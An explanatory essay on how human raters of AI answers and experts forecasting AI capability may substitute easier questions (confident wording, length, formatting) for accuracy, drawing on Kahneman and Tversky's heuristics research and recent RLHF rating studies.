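# Systematic errors in human ratings of AI outputs and in expert judgements about AI capability

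## What does it mean to answer an easier question than the one asked?

Companies that build AI systems employ many people, called raters, to judge what those systems write. A rater sees a question with one or more AI answers and reports how good each answer is, or which is best. Experts make a related judgement when they say what AI can do today or will do in ten years. Often the question is too hard for the rater or expert. Psychologists have found that people faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one instead, without noticing. If many raters or experts answer the same easier question, they make the same mistake, which affects the scores, rankings and forecasts based on their answers.

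Suppose a rater with no scientific training has a few minutes to compare two AI answers about which of two heart drugs is safer for a patient whose kidneys are failing. One answer names a drug in three sentences and adds that the dose depends on a blood test. The other recommends the other drug in six paragraphs, with headings and percentages and without a single "may" or "probably". The short answer is right, but she has no means of telling. She can easily see that the long answer is thorough and sounds sure, so she marks it as more accurate and, if asked, would say that she had judged accuracy.

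This rater is fictional, but real raters do get such questions. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says that in December 2024 Google told contractors who evaluate its Gemini models to stop skipping questions outside their expertise. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip tasks that required critical expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives a niche cardiology question as an example of what contractors could previously skip. Another rater told the Guardian, as Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts, that she was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These press accounts cover one company's contractors, and they show that raters get such questions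 but not what the raters did with them.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Shane Frederick named this switch attribute substitution. *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture in economics (Kahneman, 2002), defines it as assessing a related property that comes more readily to mind (the heuristic attribute) in place of the property a person has to assess (the target attribute). A heuristic is a rule of thumb. For example, a judge who has to decide "is this answer correct?" (the target question) instead answers "does this answer sound sure?" (the substitute question). The features she uses to answer the substitute question, here length, headings and firm wording, are called cues. In Kahneman's own example, someone who has to say what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer as if the question were whether examples of quick break-ups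 come easily to mind.

People answer an easier question only when three conditions hold. The first is that the target property is hard to assess. Nobody substitutes an easier question when giving their own date of birth, because they remember it. How hard a property is to assess depends on the judge as well as the question, so a cardiologist might see at once that the long answer recommends the wrong drug.

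A related property must also come readily to mind, or be what psychologists call accessible. People register some properties without trying, including size, similarity, whether something is surprising, whether they like it, and how easily they can take it in. Other properties become accessible because of what has just happened. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the journal version of the lecture, describes a survey in which Fritz Strack and colleagues asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers had a correlation of only 0.12 when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question came first. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of numbers have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect line.) Kahneman interprets this as the dating question leaving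 many students with a feeling about their love life, which they then reported as their happiness. If he is right, nobody can list every substitute question, and the order of items on a rating form might create a new substitute.

The remaining condition is that reflective thought does not catch the switch, and this needs a word about how people check themselves.

### Two modes of thought and a blurred mountain

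Kahneman distinguishes an intuitive mode of thought, which is fast, effortless and hard to control, from a reflective mode, which is slow and effortful and can follow explicit rules. Psychologists often label them System 1 and System 2. Kahneman treats the picture of two agents in the head, one supervising the other, as shorthand for a prediction that more people will blurt out the first answer that occurs to them if they have to keep a list of words in memory while they work on a problem.

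He is referring to a puzzle of Frederick's in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Yet 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave the wrong answer, which they could have caught by adding the two prices. People check their first thoughts lightly even when checking takes almost no effort, and the rater with the cardiology question has no check that easy.

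Expertise does not guarantee that people check their intuitive answers either. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2012, first published in 2002), Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings. The respondents, several of whom had written statistics textbooks, put too much confidence in results from small samples, although most could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation.

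An example from eyesight shows why the resulting errors are predictable. Distant mountains look blurred because there is more air between them and the observer, so blur is a good cue to distance, and people rely on it without deciding to. But haze also blurs mountains, so people overestimate their distance on hazy days and underestimate it on very clear ones. Anyone who knows that people judge distance by blur, and knows the weather, can predict the direction of the error.

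In their early work, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky treated such errors as an inevitable result of relying on the cue. Kahneman later thought this explanation was incomplete, because observers know whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, but usually don't. He therefore counts two failures. The intuitive mode fails because the visual system does not correct for haze, so the mountain looks too far away. The reflective mode fails because the observer then reports that impression as a distance without adjusting it.

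Raters plausibly treat confident prose as a sign of accuracy, much as people treat blur as a sign of distance. Among human writers, detail and confidence may accompany knowledge often enough to be a useful cue. The cue is unreliable when a system writes equally fluent, confident paragraphs whether or not it has the facts right, just as blur is unreliable on a hazy day. A rater may even know this about AI systems in general and still not mark the answer down for it. Time pressure is one thing that makes such corrections rarer.

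### Tom W. and Linda

So far, substitution could be just an after-the-fact explanation. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested it in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, using a task where good statistical reasoning and substitution would lead to opposite answers.

The study used three separate groups. In the first, 69 people estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. These estimates are the base rates, meaning how common each field is before one knows anything about a particular student. The second group, of 65 people, read a sketch of a student named Tom W. It described him as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order and tidy systems, and with little sympathy for other people. It said his writing was dull, with some corny puns and flashes of science fiction. This group ranked the nine fields by how similar Tom was to the typical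 student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students at three major universities, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them now.

The sketch fitted small fields better than large ones. The psychology students learned that a psychologist had written it while Tom was still at school, based on projective tests, in which a person's reactions to ambiguous material such as inkblots supposedly reveal character. Psychology students have a low opinion of those tests. Asked how often predictions from them would pick the right field, they gave a median of 23%, against 53% for predictions from a school-leaver's own account of his interests and plans. With such poor evidence, a sensible forecaster relies on the base rates and ranks the large fields high.

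The students did the reverse. The table gives five of the nine fields; a rank of 1 would mean most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Mean rank for similarity | Mean rank for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

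Across all nine fields, judged likelihood correlated with similarity at 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom likelier to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the base-rate estimates put the odds at about 3 to 1 the other way. The fields that suited Tom were the uncommon ones: in his lecture Kahneman gives the correlation between similarity and base rates as −0.65. (The published figures differ a little. In the original article −0.65 is the correlation between judged *likelihood* and base rates, and the 2003 version has −0.62 for similarity and −0.63 for likelihood. Since the two rankings nearly coincide, the argument survives either way.)

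Ignorance of the base rates does not explain this. In a follow-up study, Kahneman and Tversky gave other participants several personality sketches, then asked about a student called Don without describing him. For Don, the likelihood rankings did track the base rates, with a correlation of 0.74. People used what they knew about the size of the fields when they had no description on which to base an easier judgement.

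Another experiment in the same article measured this neglect. One group was told that a set of descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both judged how probable it was that each person described was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior information, the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, whatever the description contains. If the first group gives a probability of 50%, the second should give about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. One description, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, gave no information about his profession, and the median judgement was 50% in both groups. With no description at all, people correctly answered 30% and 70%, so even an uninformative description led them to disregard the proportions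 they had been given.

The Linda study has the same design and a starker result. Linda is 31 and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People ranked eight statements about her present life, including a short one that she works as a bank teller and a longer one that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. Of those who ranked the statements by resemblance, 85% put the longer statement above the shorter, which is reasonable, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more. Of those who ranked by probability, 89% did the same. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a simpler version in which 142 undergraduates saw only those two statements, and 85% chose the longer one as more probable. Internists,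 despite their knowledge of the subject, made the corresponding mistake about combinations of symptoms in 91% of cases on average.

Psychologists still argue over whether some of these answers are errors or reflect a different understanding of the word "probable". The 0.97 correlation is between group averages, which can match even if not everyone in the group made the same substitution. The studies make substitution a serious candidate explanation for what raters and forecasters do, but nobody in them was judging an AI system, so researchers have to test the explanation on ratings and forecasts.

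### Why more judges do not cure it

Organisations that distrust a single rater usually hire several and average them. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error.

Suppose an answer deserves 4 points out of 10 for accuracy, and five raters give it 2, 5, 4, 6 and 3. Their errors are random, some too high and some too low, and here they cancel out, so the average is exactly 4. Now suppose each rater also adds 3 points because the answer sounds confident. They give 5, 8, 7, 9 and 6, and the average is 7. The extra 3 points are a systematic error, which averaging doesn't remove because it raises every rating.

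If independent raters share a lean of *b* points and also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of *n* raters is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding raters shrinks only the σ²/*n* part. With a scatter of 1.5 points and no lean, the typical error falls from 1.5 points for one rater to 0.15 for a hundred. With the same scatter and a lean of 3 points, it falls from 3.4 to 3.0, and adding more raters can't bring it below 3.

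A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single rater. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong one of two answers, a single rater is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel also looks more trustworthy, because its verdict hardly changes from one sample of raters to the next. Agreement among judges, such as the psychology students' close agreement about Tom W., is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

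### What raters and forecasters have to judge

Rating tasks come in a few standard formats. The rater may give a single answer a score, say from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, she picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, as in the cardiology case. She doesn't have to decide what a 5 means, but she still has to interpret "better". With a rubric, she marks an answer on each of several listed criteria, such as whether it names the right drug, mentions the blood test and avoids unsafe advice.

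A specific rubric can turn a hard question into several that a rater can answer, but vague criteria may not. Kahneman and Ilana Ritov had people assess 37 public causes on four scales: how important the issue was, how much they would donate, whether they would back political action, and how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four rankings were very similar. Kahneman infers that people answered all four questions from one feeling, how strongly the cause moved them. Raters who score "accuracy", "helpfulness" and "clarity" separately could likewise be reporting one general impression.

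Companies use ratings both to measure their systems and to train them. Google said, in a statement reproduced by Futurism, that its quality raters' feedback is used for measurement and does not directly affect its algorithms or models. Developers who train on ratings commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on many human ratings to predict what score or preference a person would give, then adjust the AI system so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The raters' habits of judgement therefore become part of what the system learns.

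Judgements about capability concern what a system can do across many tasks, and much of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with an answer key or programming problems with automatic tests. Benchmarks like these do not need a rater to decide whether an answer sounds right, but people still have to judge, without an answer key, what the score means outside the test.

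The time horizon measures capability in human working time. Researchers record how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, and it would be shorter at an 80% success rate.

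A capability forecast is a claim about a system that does not exist yet, such as the year in which AI will be able to do all of a translator's paid work, or the probability that some model will pass a given benchmark by a given date. The forecasters may be AI researchers, specialists in the relevant occupation, or superforecasters, whom researchers have selected for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events. Their errors are harder to study than those of raters. An experimenter can show raters the same facts in hesitant and confident wording and see whether their scores change. With a forecast, researchers must wait years for the correct answer, and they get one only if the question was precise enough. Even then, a forecaster who was wrong may have answered an easier question or may have been unlucky.

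## How can one tell that a rater has answered a different question?

Researchers have to look for patterns in many people's judgements to tell when raters have answered an easier question. Asking the raters does not help, because people who do this do not notice it. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) draws on three methods: having separate groups answer the target question and the suspected substitute, varying a cue while the property in question stays the same, and comparing judgements with measured values. All three can be used on ratings of AI answers.

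### Asking separate groups

One can ask one group of raters which answers are accurate and another group, which never hears the word "accurate", which answers sound sure. If the first group is judging how sure the answers sound, the two sets of results will nearly match, as judgements of likelihood and similarity did for Tom W.

Different people have to answer the two questions, because anyone who sees both may notice how they are related and correct their answers. Kahneman and Tversky showed this with a new version of the Linda problem. They asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Of the students who estimated both numbers, 64% gave a number for feminist bank tellers that was no higher than their number for bank tellers. When different students made the two estimates, the median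 was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers.

Close agreement between the groups does not prove substitution. If the sure-sounding answers in the sample are mostly the accurate ones, the groups will agree even though each has answered its own question well. Accuracy could also affect ratings of tone, because knowledgeable raters may think an answer sounds surer when they can see that it is right. Researchers therefore need answers that sound sure but are inaccurate, or sound unsure but are accurate.

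### Changing the cue while the facts stay the same

A researcher can write a plain and an assertive version of the same answer and show each rater one of them at random. The facts are identical, so a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the wording. Experimenters have done this with AI answers. The following figures, invented to illustrate how to read such a result, give the percentage of raters who judged each kind of answer accurate.

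| | Plain wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 70% | 80% |
| False answer | 40% | 60% |

The figure is 30 points higher for true answers than for false ones when the wording is plain and 20 points higher when it is assertive, an average of 25. Assertive wording raises it by 10 points for true answers and 20 for false ones, an average of 15. The two rows would match if the raters had judged only how sure an answer sounded, and the two columns would match if they had judged only accuracy. As a group, then, these raters respond to both accuracy and wording. With equal numbers of true and false answers, they judge 65% of the plain ones correctly and 60% of the assertive ones.

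Individual raters may behave quite differently from the group. Exactly the percentages in the table could come from 100 raters of whom 40 accept every answer, 20 reject every answer, 20 judge by truth alone, 10 judge by wording alone, and 10 accept any answer that is either true or assertive. Only the last 10 combine truth and wording, while the 10 who judge by wording alone have replaced the question completely. To find out which kind of rater someone is, a researcher has to give her many answers of all four sorts.

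Rewording can also change more than the researcher intends. "The safer drug is probably A" and "The safer drug is A" are different claims, and if A is safer, a rater may reasonably give more credit to the firmer claim. Headings are easier to add or remove without changing the content.

### Comparing ratings with the truth

Specialists can establish which answers are right, and researchers can then count how often raters go wrong and in which direction. Only this comparison measures how large the errors are on the answers raters actually see, but it doesn't show what caused them, since a rater who knows no cardiology will make mistakes whichever question she answers. Substitution becomes a better explanation if the mistakes cluster on false answers that are long and assertive and on true answers that are short and hesitant.

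The size of an error reveals little about its cause, as an example from Kahneman and Tversky shows. R. S. May tested students on their knowledge of psychology, and they got 72% of the answers right. Their confidence in each answer averaged 81%, but they estimated that they had got 63% right overall. They were 9 points too high when judging single answers and 9 points too low when judging the whole test, although both judgements concerned the same answers. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people base their confidence in one answer on the arguments for and against it, but base the overall estimate on how hard the test seemed or how much they think they know. Comparing the students' judgements with their actual score establishes both errors, but this explanation needs separate evidence.

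A researcher whose test items are mostly confident falsehoods will make raters' trust in confident wording look worse than it is in their ordinary work. Kahneman and Tversky concede that deliberately tricky questions can create an appearance of overconfidence, but they cite studies with randomly drawn questions in which people were still overconfident when the questions were slightly harder.

### Did people understand the question differently?

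Some apparent errors may be sensible answers to the question as people understood it. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1996) points out that "probable" in everyday English can mean "plausible", and Linda's description makes "feminist bank teller" more plausible than "bank teller". In studies he cites, about 20 to 50% of people also seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist. On that reading, "Linda is a feminist bank teller" can be the more probable statement.

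He also considers heuristics such as judging by resemblance too vague to be proved wrong. If people neglect base rates, researchers can attribute this to judging by resemblance, and if people rely on base rates too much, researchers can say that they "anchored" on the base rate and adjusted too little. He denies that the Linda result shows inconsistent reasoning when separate groups judge the two statements, because no individual has contradicted herself.

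Kahneman and Tversky answer that nobody has to define resemblance in advance, because a separate group can measure it. They address the point about individuals by comparing their method to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient has taken both. They add that most people would also rather bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller than on her being a bank teller, even though the second bet wins whenever the first does. The betting result makes it less likely that people used "probable" to mean plausible. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people took "bank teller" to exclude feminists, since anyone who read it that way would have good reason to prefer the first bet.

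*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* finds that Gigerenzer's position is milder than his opponents made it out to be. He accepts that some standards apply to judgements about single cases, but objects that researchers have simply assumed which ones apply.

Part of the dispute could be tested by experiment. Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone who was one or the other, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In his study, 30% of the people who judged that phrase had asked which meaning was intended. He and Kahneman then designed three experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Different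 groups judged different descriptions, including Hertwig's clumsier but clearer "bank tellers and are feminists". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues publicly registered a plan to repeat the work, then did so with 1,032 people recruited online (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
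|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, with one other category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with five others to rank first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the error only when people judged the description by itself. Kahneman suspected that people tend to judge by overall resemblance when they compare the description with other categories, and to analyse it when they see it alone. The two men published the results without agreeing on how to interpret them. In the larger replication, which also used no other categories, the clearer wording made no difference. With either phrase, people's estimates were about twice as high as for plain bank tellers. An ambiguous "and" is therefore a poor explanation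 for the error in the Linda problem.

The replication also included James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were "Republicans and artists", so the error did not appear. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's objection, because a theory of substitution that explains the error for Linda should also explain in advance why it does not occur for James.

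If researchers suspect that raters take "accurate" on a rating form to mean "thorough", they can ask instead whether the answer names the safer drug. If raters still favour the longer answer, that misreading does not fully explain their preference.

### Does an earlier question change the answer?

The question before can change how people understand the next one. In the study of dating and happiness, which Kahneman reads as a case of substitution, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, gave questionnaires to three groups of 60 students. Two of the groups differed only in the order of the questions, and putting the dating question first raised the correlation from about zero to 0.66. (Kahneman gives the lower figure as 0.12, but it was −0.12, which does not differ reliably from zero.)

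The remaining group also answered the dating question first, but after an introduction that mentioned two areas of life that may matter for well-being. The correlation in this group was only 0.15. Strack and colleagues attribute this to conversational habits. A man who has just told someone how his wife is, and is then asked "And how is your family?", will assume the question is about his children. Students who saw the two questions as a pair likewise left dating out when they reported on life in general. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked how happy students were with their dating, with correlations of 0.16, 0.55 and 0.26.

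The order affected which students called themselves happy, but average happiness did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who checked only the average would have missed the effect.

Later evidence suggests that these effects are usually weak. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack writes on his blog, Replication Index, that other researchers have found much smaller effects, often too small to distinguish from chance. He cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, from his 2005 paper with Oishi, *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgements*. In another post, he adds that the pattern varies from study to study. Schimmack is a critic of the original research and is summarising his own work, so his verdict is not neutral. The effect may also depend on who answers. *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across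 Cultures*, by Saeki, Oishi and colleagues, found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese participants to the areas of life they were happiest with, particularly after answering questions about those areas. The 0.66 figure is therefore a bad guide to how often the order of items on a rating form leads raters to answer a substitute question. A company can test this on its own form by randomising the order.

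### Is the cue a fair guide, or do raters simply like it?

Relying on a cue can be reasonable. Suppose that in a rater's ordinary work, 65% of assertive answers and 50% of plain ones are right. If she has nothing else to go on, she should trust the assertive answers 15 points more, which is the average effect of wording in the invented experiment. The experimenter paired each style equally often with true and false answers, so wording doesn't predict accuracy there, but the rater wasn't told this. If assertive and plain answers are right equally often in her ordinary work too, the same 15 points are entirely error. To show that raters rely too much on a cue, researchers therefore have to measure how well it predicts accuracy among ordinary answers.

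Raters may also like headings or a confident tone for their own sake. Preferring the answer with headings is legitimate if the question is which answer is better, but it is an error if the question is which is more accurate. Researchers can separate taste from mistaken belief by paying raters for every judgement that matches the verified truth. Payment gives raters who merely like headings a reason to disregard them, while raters who think headings are a sign of accuracy will keep favouring them.

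Payment doesn't always remove an error. Kahneman and Tversky report that most people chose the logically worse bet in a dice game with real payoffs. Gigerenzer replies that this error, too, largely disappears when people judge how often the outcomes would occur. If so, these people held a mistaken belief that a better question could correct.

### Did the rater have an opinion at all?

A rater asked to score a greeting out of 100 may have no opinion of it and enter a number because the form requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers who use RLHF often mistake such numbers for human values. They distinguish four types of response, which the table illustrates with cases from PRISM, a collection of human ratings of AI answers. In each case, the same rater scored an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least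 15 points.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but gives a score anyway | A greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The task, or the way the rater carried it out, went wrong | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
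| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not have settled yet | An AI's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These 44 cases come from a set of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, each pair scored by one rater. In 136 of the pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the least consistent raters supplied few pairs each, so the 56% may be based on only a few judgements per person. The numbers in the table also need careful reading, because the researchers assigned types largely by content. They counted an erratic score for a greeting as a non-attitude because there is so little in a greeting to have a view about. The table also omits the repeated ratings that did agree.

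Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to check a rater's consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing the rater's answers to several items about the same value. They applied the first check to PRISM and the second to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request with the same purpose.

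In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so their inconsistency did not average out as random scatter would. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13-point gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering produces, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves gave equally many ratings.

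The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to give inconsistent scores, so high harm scores and consistency would tend to occur together anyway. There is also no verified list of harmful prompts to check the verdicts against, so the flipped verdicts could be better or worse than the old ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way leads to better reward models.

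They also consider the simplest explanation, that the raters were careless, but reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and gave steady scores on clear-cut items, and that it varied with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it may well account for cases like the score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt.

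A rater can consistently answer the wrong question. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect this. Repeating an item also fails to detect a rater who always judges accuracy by confident wording, because she will make the same mistake both times. A researcher can detect her error only by changing the wording while keeping the facts the same.

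### Could the rater's own state be responsible?

A rater's state of mind might also systematically bias her choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, offer unconditional validation, and are slow to move on to advice. Such a rater might be judging which answer feels more comforting when she was asked which is better.

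If, for example, a fifth of all ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points (0.2 × 0.15). Adding more raters who work under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

No study has yet shown that psychological strain makes people who compare AI answers prefer validating ones. The evidence of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Anyone who holds the rating records can still test their proposal. If they are right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow as she sees more distressing material, and the change should appear on prompts about crisis or loneliness but hardly at all on neutral ones. It would count against the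 proposal if her choices stayed steady once researchers allowed for changes in topic, AI model and instructions.

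## What do raters judge in place of the quality of an AI answer?

Researchers have mostly studied four cues that raters may judge in place of quality: an answer's length, its formatting, confident or complex wording, and agreement with the person who asked. The evidence is strongest for confident wording, because experimenters have varied it and also checked whether the answers were accurate. The results for length are mixed. Longer explanations make people more confident that an answer is correct, but people usually reject an answer that is merely padded.

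### Assertive and complex wording

Raters miss more false statements when an answer is worded confidently. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found this with models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. Those models are long out of date and their error rates don't describe current models, but the study is still useful because it compares raters' verdicts with carefully checked answers.

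Hosking and colleagues first examined what goes into an overall score. They collected a total of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Four models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of paid online raters marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, misrepresenting the source or stating something false. A different group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the marked errors. An error's weight is how many points the score is expected to fall when that error is present, and the method sets very weak weights to zero.

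Six of the ten kinds of error received a weight. The other four occurred in under 1% of texts, too rarely to show how much raters mind them. Refusals lowered the score most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source also lowered it, but by much less. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* found similar priorities using deliberately flawed answers. Those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

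Factual errors may have a small weight partly because the people marking errors missed some of them, so the small weight doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to the truth. When a false text is passed as sound, it is counted among the texts without errors, which makes that group look worse and shrinks the weight. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

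The experiment also tested raters with texts that answered a different prompt from the one they saw. These texts were off topic but no more likely to be false, and raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still marked these texts more often for false statements and self-contradiction. A bad overall impression seems to have affected ratings on unrelated criteria, much as one feeling seemed to drive all four ratings of public causes in Kahneman and Ritov's study. Checking for specific errors can also affect the overall rating. When raters did this before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely.

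For the main test, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. A separate group of raters confirmed that the answers differed as intended. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 new answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which the main raters found a false statement, and the percentage in which the researchers did.

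| Style of answer | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported false statements about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found them half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. This would be expected if raters were partly judging how sure an answer sounded when asked whether it contained a false statement. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence to check a pair of answers for every kind of error, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

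The style instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The 22-point gap between raters and researchers on assertive answers, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

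Raters reported about as many false statements in simple answers as in complex ones, although Hosking and colleagues had thought complex language might make the writer seem knowledgeable. The researchers themselves found somewhat fewer false statements in the complex answers, so raters who trusted complex language a little more might have been right.

Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded to a separate group, and at 0.53 with how complex they sounded. Both correlations are well below the 0.97 between likelihood and similarity for Tom W. They also don't establish cause, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. Assertiveness and quality don't always go together, as Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same quality score.

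### Longer explanations and padded answers

A long explanation can make an answer seem more likely to be correct without helping people tell whether it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model was to have answered a question correctly. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or general trivia. Most could not judge the academic answers themselves. When they had to choose an answer with the model's help, they kept the model's choice 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's choice was right 39% of the time.

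In the experiment on length, 179 of these people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, without reasons. People's confidence rose with each increase in length. To measure how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasons, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

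The same people also trusted an answer more when it began "I am somewhat sure" than when it began "I am not sure", and most when it began "I am sure". The experimenters had set how confident each answer sounded without regard to whether it was right, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which current models have long surpassed. They answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low. This selection makes people's overtrust in the models look greater than it would on ordinary questions. The selection doesn't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

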